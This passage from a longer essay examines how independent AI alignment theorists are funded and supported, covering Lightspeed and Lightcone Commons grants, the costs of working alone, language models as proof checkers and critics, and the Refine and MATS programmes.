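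Habryka replied that the critic had misunderstood the process, because it included speculation grants, which were the fastest way of deciding grants that he knew of. He said that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get one, and that the full round had kept to its dates or overrun them by a week or two. The July email is hard to reconcile with the two-week claim, unless its recipients had already received an answer. His claim about the full round is more plausible, because the promised 60 days ran out in early August, so a decision on 14 August would have been a little over a week late. A theorist without an employer could use a speculation grant to pay the next month's rent, but without one had to wait for the evaluators.

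### Which grants went to theory

Lightspeed planned to distribute $5 million and recommended $9.62 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table splits most of the grants into two tranches. The first totals about $5.7 million, close to the original plan, and the second about $3.9 million. Of the 95 entries, 27 received nothing in the first tranche. This fits Habryka's account that Lightspeed reversed some of its rejections when more money arrived, so whether those applicants got a grant depended on the size of the budget.

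These entries have the clearest connection to theory.

| Entry | Recipient | First tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | Named person | $203,200 | $269,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | Named person | $210,000 | $266,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | Named person | $85,400 | $100,400 |
| Fox Agency Research | Named person | $31,500 | $32,500 |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | Event | $9,000 | $9,000 |
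| Orthogonal | Organisation | $438,000 | $493,000 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Organisation | $316,900 | $339,900 |

The four entries under individuals' names total $668,100, about 7% of the round. Orthogonal, an agent foundations organisation founded by Tamsin Leake, was due almost three-quarters as much. It also had a $275,000 speculation grant, which replaced its second tranche, so the fund intended it to receive $713,000 in total. Earlier that year, Leake had received $30,000 for six months as an individual from the Long-Term Future Fund. ALTER's grant was for general support, and the organisation also does work other than theory.

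A grant's title is weak evidence of how the money will be spent. For most of the individual grants, the table gives no purpose beyond a note that Lightspeed would announce it. Only Jha's title mentions agent foundations, so a strict count of individual theorists comes to $100,400, about 1% of the round. James Payor's 2026 funding for the foundations of formal verification suggests that his 2023 grant also paid for theory. "Cognition Theory" could mean mathematics or a study of how trained networks compute. "Shard Theory Model Internals", at $116,500, has "theory" in its name but sounds like a project that examines the inner workings of models.

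Six more people are listed with titles that say only "AI Safety Research" or "Alignment Research", and their grants total $584,200. If all six were theorists, the share for individual theory would rise to 13%. Each person's later publications are better evidence of whether they worked on theory than these titles. Lightspeed also supported theory indirectly by recommending $197,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded people like Kosoy and Leake.

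The table lists only successful applicants, so it can't show whether evaluators favoured theory. If 7% of the money requested had been for theory, 7% of the grants would mean that theorists did about as well as other applicants.

### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own. He thought further rounds would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year for operations, which he couldn't raise. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, said it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to hand out millions of dollars.

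By that estimate, operations would have cost only about 5% of what Lightspeed distributed, but donors who were willing to fund research would not pay for the work of selecting grants. The problem is greatest for small grants, because reading a theorist's application and arranging the payment takes about as much effort as handling a request for several times as much money.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's next attempt, Lightcone Commons, charges for that work. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. On a first round of $15 million to $25 million, the platform's 3% would be $450,000 to $750,000, roughly the annual sum that Lightspeed never raised. The actual income will be lower because the largest funders pay reduced fees.

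The 2% fee gives evaluators little reason to spend time on solo grants. An evaluator earns $800 for a $40,000 grant to a theorist and $8,000 for a $400,000 grant to an organisation. Judging the theorist may take longer, as it did when Habryka had to consult researchers at several institutions about Kosoy's agenda. Evaluators who care about their reputation with funders may do the work anyway, since funders can read their reasoning before deciding whom to follow.

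The pledges that Habryka listed at the launch total about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million, provided that others gave as much. Dustin Moskovitz, whose giving is handled by Coefficient Giving, offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing at the time, offered about $2 million. Funders can join or leave at any time until they commit to their final amounts.

Lightcone Commons keeps the central rule of the S-process but changes how funders share costs. Funders and evaluators each list what they would pay for, in order of priority, and when several want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the last $50,000. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. The theorist in the earlier example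 would still get $40,000 from A, whatever B thought.

Several other changes affect theorists:

- **Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires its evaluators to familiarise themselves with every application in the round. Mowshowitz described more than 200 applications in the 2026 round and an official time budget of 30 hours, which leaves about nine minutes for each. On Lightcone Commons somebody who understands agent foundations can spend the whole time on theory. But if no such person takes part, theory applications may get no serious reading at all.
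- **An applicant no longer needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms.** The parent fund generally expects one, although its evaluators can admit an application without it. That rule meant a theorist had to win over one person with a budget before the evaluators looked properly.
- **Matching money gets no special treatment.** According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), its algorithm gave a boost to applicants who took some of their funding as a matching pledge, which the funder pays only as other donors give. An independent researcher has few other donors to match.

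Seven evaluators had agreed to take part in the first round when it was announced. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, where much of agent foundations began. They can judge this kind of theory better than most people, but they won't necessarily rank it highly. Parikh and Habryka had already judged theorists for the Long-Term Future Fund. A theorist would benefit most from an evaluator who understands the mathematics and has attracted a large share of the funders' money. A funder who already trusts an evaluator may need only two or three hours to take part, so many funders will probably rely on evaluators they already know.

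Individuals can apply without a charity. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the platform decides whether a person's work counts as charitable and provides fiscal sponsorship if it does. If it does not, the person can still get money from funders who can make other kinds of grants. The platform thus takes on much of the legal work that Parikh found burdensome at the Long-Term Future Fund, and its 3% fee pays for this. The form has four required parts, on the project, the use of the money, the people and the logistics, and applicants can edit it after submitting. People in Russia and India will probably not get a grant, because Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money there.

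Rounds take place every three months, and applications are due about two months before the decisions. A theorist who just missed the first deadline, in August 2026, would wait five months for a decision, until about 23 January 2027, and then up to another month for the money. The median applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund heard back in 29 days.

Direct grants, the platform's version of speculation grants, are supposed to fill that gap. A funder gives a grantor a budget, which the grantor can use to pay a theorist at once. If the next round awards the theorist money, the first part of it refills the grantor's budget. If the round awards nothing, the money is gone from the budget unless the funder chooses to replace some of it. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two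 weeks.

Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on what those grants funded. Counting the theorists in a list of grants involves the same guesswork as the 2023 table, and a low count could mean that evaluators ranked theory low or that few theorists applied. The applications would show which explanation is right, but by default only the platform's funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see them.

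## What working alone costs a theorist, and what reduces the cost

A theorist with a solo grant has six to twelve months of funding and nobody to report to. *Some advice on independent research*, by a doctoral student with about a year of experience on independent projects, describes how such a grant tends to go. The researcher makes some progress, then meets obstacles that are bigger than they looked. They narrow the project, find it still too ambitious, and pick out one small question from it. By then the grant has nearly run out, so they write up something unfinished, get some kind comments, and move on dissatisfied.

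The writer is guessing from experience and doesn't count how many grants end this way. But the researcher in the story had three separate problems: nobody to point out the obstacle early, nobody to show them how to cut a project down, and no money to continue once they had found a question of the right size.

The same post gives a reason to think few people should work independently. Organisations want to hire anyone who can set an agenda, do the research and correct their own mistakes, and someone who lacks those skills is unlikely to do good research alone. The post allows exceptions, including people whose agenda no organisation is pursuing, and gives John Wentworth as an example. Agent foundations fits this exception well, because few organisations work on it.

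### Slow criticism

A theorist can work from badly chosen definitions for months without any sign of the mistake, because it is still possible to prove correct theorems about them. Broken code usually crashes, and a botched experiment often gives a result that makes no sense, but a bad definition goes unnoticed until somebody else reads the work and objects.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced AI safety researchers agree when they judge research proposals. Working in groups of four, the researchers each rated the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with one other member of the group and revised their ratings. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, it matched 68% of the time if the researchers were strongly confident.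 The other pair had not taken part in that discussion, so the gain did not come simply from two people persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

Strong confidence explains part of the gain, since agreement stayed near chance at lower confidence even after discussion. The proposals were also for experiments, and theoretical proposals may be harder to judge. Still, a theorist working alone has only the first reading, and it is of their own proposal.

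Working alone also makes it hard to know when to stop. An independent researcher in London, a few months into full-time work, found that their ideas improved slowly and could not tell whether to stick with one or try another. Newcomers to experimental work are often told to work in sprints of a week or two and drop the project after each one unless it looks very promising. An independent security researcher, whose first paper in the field was accepted by a workshop in 2026, disagreed because switching projects whenever things got difficult had held them back before. That paper took eight months, with two weeks to check that the idea was possible, four months of experiments, and another four of writing, including some strategic mistakes.

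*Some advice on independent research* suggests asking how likely it is that exploring further would change your final decision. A supervisor often makes this judgment for a student who doesn't want to waste the work already done. Theorists on solo grants have to make it themselves, and with less evidence, because a promising theory and a hopeless one can look much the same after six months.

### Drift from what the field needs

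In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, guest manager Daniel Eth set out the risks of long-term independent research while recommending $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin's third grant from the fund. McCaslin worked on AI forecasting, and had written a report comparing bird and primate brains and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. Her work was not alignment theory, but it posed a similar difficulty because it drew judgements from very little data and Eth thought many academics would dismiss it as too speculative.

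Eth thought the largest risk was research "becoming detached from the actual concerns of a field" and so being worth almost nothing. Eth saw no sign of this in McCaslin's work and described the risk partly for the benefit of other independent researchers. However, McCaslin's reports had already received less attention than Eth thought they deserved, because independent work is less likely to have an organisation or network that passes it around.

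Eth gave no figures, and the one researcher under discussion had avoided the main danger, so this is a fund manager's judgement about a risk. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an employee hears every day what colleagues are stuck on, while an independent researcher has to work it out from published posts, which leave out much of what people in the field think.

Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* repeats an observation by Adam Shimi that most people who try to go in a direction nobody has tried end up drifting in the most obvious one, which everybody has tried. Wentworth advises using knowledge that others in the field lack. Systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory had all helped Wentworth think about agency.

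Lack of feedback can also push people out of theory. One independent researcher expected newcomers to move into experimental areas once they discovered how hard it is to work without feedback. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their outputs, is especially attractive because researchers can run small experiments with existing tools and get quick answers. Theorists who switch may become more productive and happier, but if many do, the field loses theoretical work for a reason unrelated to its value.

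### Nobody to teach research

Doctoral students and junior staff in industry learn research skills from their supervisors. A solo grant pays for time but doesn't ensure that the grantee learns these skills. Grantees also receive no certificate at the end, so they have to produce their own evidence of what they have learned.

*Some advice on independent research* found that people who asked for advice about independent research often wanted to understand and replicate existing work instead, which the post calls upskilling. One reader had confused the two and attempted something entirely original without knowing enough to tell what was new or which parts would be hard. The reader learned something from trying, but the disappointment led to a long period of procrastination.

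This advice is harder to follow in theoretical research. A newcomer to machine learning can reproduce a published experiment and compare the numbers. Reworking a published proof in agent foundations is good practice in mathematics, but it does not teach a newcomer how to choose a definition or tell which problem is worth a year of work.

Wentworth, who never went to graduate school, is a partial counterexample. But Wentworth's undergraduate courses were much like a doctoral programme, and the guide is mainly for people who already have graduate-level technical skills.

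### Loneliness and motivation

Loneliness can reduce a theorist's output as well as their happiness. Most people work harder when colleagues will ask how the work is going. Without colleagues, a theorist who loses heart in the third month may do little until the final report is due. One person who had worked both alone and with others found working alone much harder, because they missed the inspiration and wanted other people's approval. The independent researcher in London was looking for people to work alongside and exchange regular feedback with, because meeting in person mattered to them. Two accounts are too few to tell how many theorists on solo grants are lonely. *Some advice on independent research* says the results of independent work vary greatly, with some people excelling and others getting almost nothing out of it.

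### Gaps in income

A theorist on a six-month grant has to apply for the next one before the current work has produced much. When the Long-Term Future Fund typically answered within a month, the theorist could apply in the fifth month. Lightcone Commons takes applications about two months before each decision and may need another month to pay, so the theorist has to apply by the end of the third month to avoid a gap. Its deadlines are three months apart. If they fall at the end of the first and fourth months, the theorist has to either apply after one month's work or risk going without pay in the seventh month.

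A year-long grant eases this problem considerably. So do direct grants, which Lightcone Commons intends to pay within a week or two. Savings help too, but a theorist living on $4,000 a month, as some Long-Term Future Fund grantees did, has little chance to build them. A university or company job offers more security, which matters most to people with families.

### Who gets through

Working alone affects who becomes an independent theorist as well as how much they produce. One critic objected to expecting newcomers to save money, study hard in isolation, publish something impressive and wait for people in the field to notice. That path selects people who can save money, are unusually motivated and can tolerate a long time alone. It loses talented people who would have to give up a lot of income, who get depressed thinking about human extinction by themselves, or who at first care more about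 interesting problems than about risk.

The critic also thought the arrangement was unfair, since the newcomer takes the risk while others get most of the benefit. The community could reduce that risk fairly easily, but such advice makes it less likely to try. Physics and machine learning do not train people this way.

A defender replied that the advice was meant for a particular group of people, not as a plan for the whole field. It suggested taking time off to learn about the problem, then perhaps joining or starting an organisation. The defender agreed that having mentors and companions is better, but thought there were too few mentors, so the filter was necessary though not ideal.

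The critic has the stronger case where theory is concerned. A solo grant removes the need for savings only once the theorist has won it, and people without references usually write in public, unpaid, before they win one. Habryka told Wentworth that a successful applicant usually needs a clear application, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online writing that shows they understand the problem. Wentworth expected newcomers to rely mainly on the writing. People who get through this stage are probably better at working alone than those who drop out, so if they do well on a grant, that is weak evidence of how an average newcomer would do with the same stipend.

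### Why people work alone anyway

In late 2021 Wentworth was 29, made about $90,000 a year, set the research agenda alone and usually heard back on an application within about a month. Wentworth thought many researchers with doctorates and temporary teaching posts could earn more this way than at universities. Each application took a single day, but that slightly understates the effort, because most of the work goes into the posts that come before it. Wentworth regarded this writing as a central part of the job, and a theorist would want to do it anyway.

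Steven Byrnes started with lower expectations, hoping at first only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. Byrnes took up AI alignment as a serious hobby in about March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children. An early project was a talk that introduced the field to beginners. Byrnes's first original ideas, written up in blog posts, were no good. Byrnes then wrote about later ideas for around a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, having ruled out a job at an organisation because it would have meant moving to another city.

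The fund rejected the application but explained what was missing. Byrnes had little time and was still slowly working through the advice a few months later, when another funder made an offer because people had passed the rejected application around. Byrnes's route, doing research as a hobby alongside a job, costs less than Wentworth's because the job pays the bills while the researcher works through bad ideas. But it takes longer, and Byrnes called such hobbies exhausting.

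Both of them were free to choose unpopular problems. Someone else, who did AI safety work part-time and without funding, stayed outside the community because they worried that joining would push them towards fashionable topics and make them less willing to criticise institutions whose approval they might need. Someone replied that nobody escapes mainstream influence, and suggested setting aside one hour a month, or two hours a quarter, to reconsider how the work is going. A solo grant gives less of this freedom than a private income, because the theorist will soon have to ask one of a handful of funders for more money.

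Employment also shapes what people research. Writing about a doctoral student at Oxford, the fund manager Adam Gleave thought it often sensible to begin by imitating the research of those nearby, since they can give the most detailed feedback on it. Moving to other research is then difficult, because teams hire people who have done similar work. Gleave estimated a chance of about 25% that this student would not have moved to more relevant research within three years. A theorist who works alone avoids this problem but loses the feedback. Refine, the incubator described in the next section, tried to give people feedback without keeping them in other people's research.

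### Readers and collaborators

The simplest remedy is to show people unfinished work. Eth recommended this to McCaslin because it would bring criticism sooner and more people would find out what she was doing. The format of the work also affects how much feedback it gets. Habryka noticed that alignment researchers did not seem to have commented on any of the projects from one AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research. He suspected this was partly because most of the projects were in formats that take a long time to study, such as code repositories. Long proofs have the same problem, and Wentworth advised putting examples before the general explanation because even technical readers often skip dense mathematics.

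*Some advice on independent research* suggests asking for criticism before starting. The researcher writes two or three pages on the goal, why reaching it would help, the steps involved and how the project relates to other work. They then ask a more senior person whether the project seems worthwhile and small enough for one person. If they ask too early, they hear objections they could have thought of themselves, but waiting too long means the time is already lost. This works best for catching a badly chosen problem, since a busy reader will not find a mistake deep in the details.

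Submitting to a workshop or conference brings more thorough criticism, since reviewers have agreed to read the whole paper. The security researcher recommended submitting even when rejection is likely. They had given an earlier economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance at a journal, which rejected it, and then gave the security paper a 70% chance of rejection at a workshop, which accepted it. Two papers are weak evidence, but they suggest this person had not learned to judge their own work without outside readers. Conceptual theorists have fewer places to submit, though The Alignment Journal may help.

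A regular collaborator helps more than occasional readers can. The security researcher thought that explaining your thinking to one invested collaborator gives about 80% of the correction a mentor would. The figure is a guess, but the *TASTE* results point the same way, since discussion between two people was associated with better agreement with outsiders. A collaborator also makes it harder to drift for months or to stop working without anyone noticing. The collaboration can be as little as a short monthly call.

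The researcher has to find a collaborator, and most people do not announce what they are working on. A funder already knows what its grantees are working on, so it could easily help by introducing them to each other, with their permission. Theorists need to choose carefully, because a collaborator who shares all their assumptions will miss the same mistakes, while someone with different assumptions may not want to spend an hour a week on the theory.

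### Offices, visits and outside mentors

A shared office is the most direct remedy for loneliness. We can judge what one is worth with a rule of thumb from Gleave, who in 2021 would have been very glad to pay $50 for an extra productive hour from a typical junior AI safety researcher, and slightly in favour of paying $100. At $100 an hour, a desk that cost $6,000 a year would pay for itself if it added 60 productive hours, a little over one a week.

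Gleave also preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce 1, because a larger field spends more time communicating. Suppose a fund pays ten theorists $50,000 each and has another $50,000. It could pay an eleventh, or spend $5,000 on a desk, travel or a paid reader for each of the ten. By Gleave's reasoning, the second choice is better if it makes each of the ten at least 10% more productive. Nobody in these accounts measured whether such spending has that effect.

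Working in an office brings a theorist little criticism unless somebody there can follow the work. A theorist surrounded by engineers has company but nobody to question a definition. Visits can fill this gap for people who cannot move, as was the case for Byrnes. A week with two people who understand the theory may help a theorist more than a year at a desk among people who do not, though it will do less for loneliness.

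Mentors from outside the field are easier to find than mentors who work on alignment. The security researcher managed with strategic advice from people in different fields, and recommended approaching less well-known academics. Another person suggested finding a supervisor who works on something else but uses methods the theorist would find useful. A theorist could ask a logician or a probability theorist to check an argument and teach them how to write it up. Such a mentor cannot judge whether the theorem matters for alignment, so the theorist still needs a reader from the field. But the mentor does help with research skill, which posts and offices do little to improve. Even the hour a week that Evan Hubinger gave Shimi helped to reassure Gleave.

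### Grants tied to a place

Some funders offer office space as well as grants. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs shared offices called nodes in San Francisco and Berlin, with a partner node in Cape Town. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a call for applications that closed on 31 October 2026, with grants typically between $30,000 and $100,000. Applicants can request one or more of funding, office space and computing power. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a node regularly or come for concentrated stretches, because it thinks the value comes from working alongside others.

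The terms of Foresight's call suit a theorist working alone, but its subjects do not. The call covers computing that individuals or communities control, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The topics closest to alignment theory are "decentralized alignment" and human empowerment, and the latter is among the areas that receive smaller grants. Foresight also favours projects that use AI as their main tool and can show concrete results within one to three years. An agent foundations proposal would struggle to meet either criterion. An earlier round in 2026 was more open to small projects. According to a listing on the Effective Altruism website, its grants started at $10,000 and Foresight awarded about $3 million a year.

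A theorist may do better to use Foresight only for office space. Foresight Institute's launch post for the scheme, *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, invited people who were not grantees to apply for free office access. Someone with a stipend from Lightcone Commons could therefore work among other researchers in Berlin and still choose their own problem. Applicants for funding can also let Foresight share their proposal with Lightcone Commons.

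The review takes about three months, which is too slow to cover a gap in income. Foresight rejects too many people to give them individual feedback, whereas Byrnes at least learned what was missing.

### AI models as critics

Independent researchers have used language models as stand-in colleagues for some time. One held and wrote up the minutes of imaginary meetings in which GPT-4 played an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project.

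Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that by November 2026 models were solving extremely complex open mathematical problems at a remarkable rate. A theorist can have a model check a proof the same day, or have it write the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. This makes a false lemma much less likely to survive for months, though the theorist still has to judge whether the definitions describe anything real.

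Models have been worse at finding mistakes that nobody has pointed out. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (June 2026) describes experiments with economics papers that contain incorrect results. Once somebody identified the likely flaw, the models followed the reasoning very well, and ChatGPT Pro could complete a proof from the key idea. But no model identified the results as wrong without prompting. Google's Gemini at first accepted incorrect proofs and gave plausible but unfounded arguments for them. Newer models may do better. Until a theorist has tested them, it makes sense to ask a model for a counterexample to a particular lemma as well as asking whether the draft is correct.

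Using several models helps too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. This is worrying for theorists, whose drafts often fail because of something they never considered. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take up a lot of a lone researcher's time. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did count them, using 357 errors planted in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. They also built a reviewer that checks mathematics with computer algebra and looks up the papers a draft cites. Looking up the papers gave it no clear advantage on machine learning,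 perhaps because the models already know that literature. Agent foundations has a smaller literature, much of it in forum posts, so a theorist should probably give the reviewer the relevant posts.

None of this helps a theorist who has chosen the wrong problem. On *TASTE*, which contains 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experienced researchers' verdict 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which ranked with the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

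The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human verdicts came after a discussion and the models had none. A reader of *TASTE* pointed this out, and one of the researchers behind the test agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The benchmark is also small, so each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and the best model reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. But a critic that is right six times in ten is not much help to a theorist deciding whether a project is worth a year of work. All the proposals were for experiments, so the test does not directly measure how well models judge theory.

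Two other tests found weaknesses at different stages of research:

| Test | What the models did well | What they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and Myers, political economy | Designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones | Mostly failed to pick better questions |
| *IdeaTaste* (2026), four research areas | Took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers | Rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people went on to use |

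*IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with later human papers. In a blind review by experts, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success, and the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. A theorist who asks a model for an original direction should therefore expect weak suggestions. Overlap with published papers is an odd standard for a field that wants new ideas, but the experts' ratings are a separate reason for doubt. Hall and Myers, however, cite analyses according to which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at directing its own experimental research.

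AI models do better when someone can measure success. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce specific alignment failures, such as deception, in other models, and the agents' best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. Those results could be scored, but theorists cannot give models a similar score for theoretical work.

Models fall short of a human colleague on ordinary work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models can also make drift worse. The security researcher found that a model can reinforce a mistaken premise and waste a lot of time. A theorist who develops an idea in conversation with a model and then asks the same model whether the idea is good may become more confident without learning anything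 new.

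## What an incubator does: Refine and the programmes after it

Refine gave newcomers someone to criticise their unfinished ideas, whereas theorists on solo grants have to find their own critics. Adam Shimi opened it in 2022 because he knew of no programme that helped people build their own research agendas. AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS instead put newcomers to work under established researchers, an arrangement he called an accelerated PhD.

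### How Refine worked

Shimi took the model from startup incubators such as Y Combinator. His main selection criterion came from the investor Paul Graham, who had written that good founders are "relentlessly resourceful", meaning that they keep trying new things because they cannot know in advance how hard a problem will be. Conjecture ranked this trait first, access to unusual ideas second, and understanding of the alignment problem last. Shimi thought that knowing the field could even hurt, because it narrows a person's sense of which ideas are reasonable. He also argued that much good conceptual work uses only the basics of mathematics and philosophy, and he disagreed with people who told newcomers to master both or to read the whole alignment literature first.

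Applicants did a work task and could expect a decision in about a month. Those accepted received around $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, and did not have to work on Conjecture's own research. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. None was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The cohort began in France for administrative reasons before moving to London.

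Participants first read five posts that disagree about what the alignment problem is, including Wentworth's case for agent foundations. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science and a week on why alignment is hard to study. Among other things, they discussed Shimi's notion of a productive mistake, a wrong theory that other people can build on. Shimi had planned a month of this.

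For the other ten weeks, participants repeated a cycle:

1. The participant came up with an idea and explored it.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed what the idea assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed.
3. If the idea was irrelevant, less urgent than other work or impossible to improve, they closed it. The participant wrote it up and started on something new.
4. If they kept the idea open, the participant moved on to the questions that the discussion had raised.

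A participant might propose keeping an AI system safe by limiting its effects on its surroundings. Discussion might then show that the proposal depends on already knowing what counts as an effect, and the participant's next idea would try to answer that question.

Shimi had to evaluate people when he selected them and again when he reviewed the programme. During the ten weeks in between, he tried to focus only on helping them, because he thought constant evaluation wears down anyone whose work rarely pays off.

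Refine was supposed to lead into solo grants. Shimi wanted each participant to finish with a research bet, an idea promising enough for a funder to pay for about six more months of work on it, and he planned to help them write the grant applications. Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth each agreed to read the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Praise from any of them would have helped participants' applications, since managers at the Long-Term Future Fund relied heavily on references. Leake won a six-month grant from that fund in February 2023, a few months after the programme ended.

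### What came of the five

Shimi reported the outcome in November 2022, a few weeks after the cohort finished:

- Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, neither of them radically different from established approaches.
- One was still forming a bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of bringing people and resources into alignment.
- One wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

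Conjecture counted this as 0 out of 5, because the goal was to produce new researchers with radically different agendas, people like Wentworth or Kosoy. Shimi was still happy with many of the results. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, roughly one per person every two weeks of the idea cycle, and he found some of the posts exciting. The participants also met many other researchers, and all became more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas.

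In an exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. This is weak evidence, because people who have just spent three months in a small, supportive group tend to be generous, and they could only guess at the alternative. Several alignment researchers also told Shimi that the participants now understood the problem deeply. He noted that some had worked on alignment before they arrived and that he had also received negative feedback, but he thought praise meant more in a field so quick to criticise. His account does not give separate verdicts from the five researchers who had agreed to read the participants' work, which would have been the best evidence of its quality.

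### Shimi's diagnosis

Shimi thought he had never organised Refine tightly enough around its target, starting with where he advertised. He used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, who already supplied most newcomers to alignment, so he was unlikely to reach linguists or sociologists.

He also thought he should have selected harder for four traits that a future independent theorist needs: wanting to work on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generating ideas, and changing course after mistakes. Most of the five did well on these, but each had at least one to improve.

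The programme had too little structure. Much of the time went to feedback and to two of Shimi's ideas about why alignment is hard. He later wished it had included more explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research, and an early period in which participants looked for as many flaws as possible in accounts of the problem. Because participants lacked that grounding at the start, Shimi spent much of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

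These remedies conflict. A sociologist would bring ideas that the field lacks but would need a longer introduction to alignment, which would pass on more of the field's existing views. Shimi had founded Refine partly to keep newcomers from absorbing those views too early. Three months is little time to learn the problem thoroughly and then find a new way of looking at it.

### Whether the target was right

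Shimi also came to doubt the programme's target. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hard question of what somebody must do to solve alignment to the next generation. He would have accepted that if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture studying that question, and he thought he was worse at field-building than nearly every field-builder he knew.

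Relying on generalist mentors has a weakness, because anyone who understands the field well enough to criticise many approaches will probably develop their own research agenda, as Shimi did, which gives them a strong reason to stop mentoring.

Someone who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than he did. They thought that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Two of Refine's five participants had achieved that. They also thought three months was clearly too short.

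The defence is right about the time, since Byrnes and Wentworth each needed about a year or more to win a first grant. The score also set a higher standard for participants than the plan Shimi had announced in April, which required only a bet worth another six months. Two people had bets by the end, and a third was working on one. But apprenticeships also produce variations on existing approaches, so the defence gives a funder little reason to pay for an incubator in particular.

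Another suggestion was to ask established researchers whether each participant seemed well on the way to finding new directions. The researchers would consider how resourceful the person was, whether they could generate ideas and discard bad ones, and whether they faced the hard parts of the problem. Three months is long enough to judge this, and the readers Shimi had arranged could have done it. However, experts may favour people who think as they do.

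A more basic objection is that alignment doesn't need many more approaches. Someone discussing the MATS curriculum thought five to seven, or even fewer, would be best, because people and time are limited and several mature approaches used together would cover most of the problem. One of the MATS organisers replied that there was some chance the field needed a radically new paradigm. Even a modest chance seems enough to justify paying five people for three months, though it would not justify moving most of the field's money into such programmes.

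### Apprenticeship at MATS

MATS recruits its mentors before its participants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the organisers chose mentors partly by how much each agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and whether it might lead to a new paradigm. They then gave each mentor a number of places to fill. That winter, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants. A newcomer with an original problem therefore has to find a mentor whose agenda has room for it. In that cohort, 52% of final presentations were about interpretability, a share the organisers planned to reduce.

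About a quarter of the cohort said they would otherwise have done alignment research alone without a mentor, so MATS and solo grants compete for some of the same people. Of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said that taking one more participant would have slowed their own projects.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. These are some of the results:

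| Outcome or view | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems | 49% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Called peers the most valuable part or a significant part | 82% |
| Called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part | 72% |
| Met a research collaborator | 63% |

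Alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, and the results don't separate theorists from experimenters. Still, the high rating for peers suggests that a funder could supply much of what participants value without finding more mentors. The share working independently also shows that apprentices often end up in the same position as people on solo grants. One of these alumni called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met at MATS had made a great difference. Another had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful.

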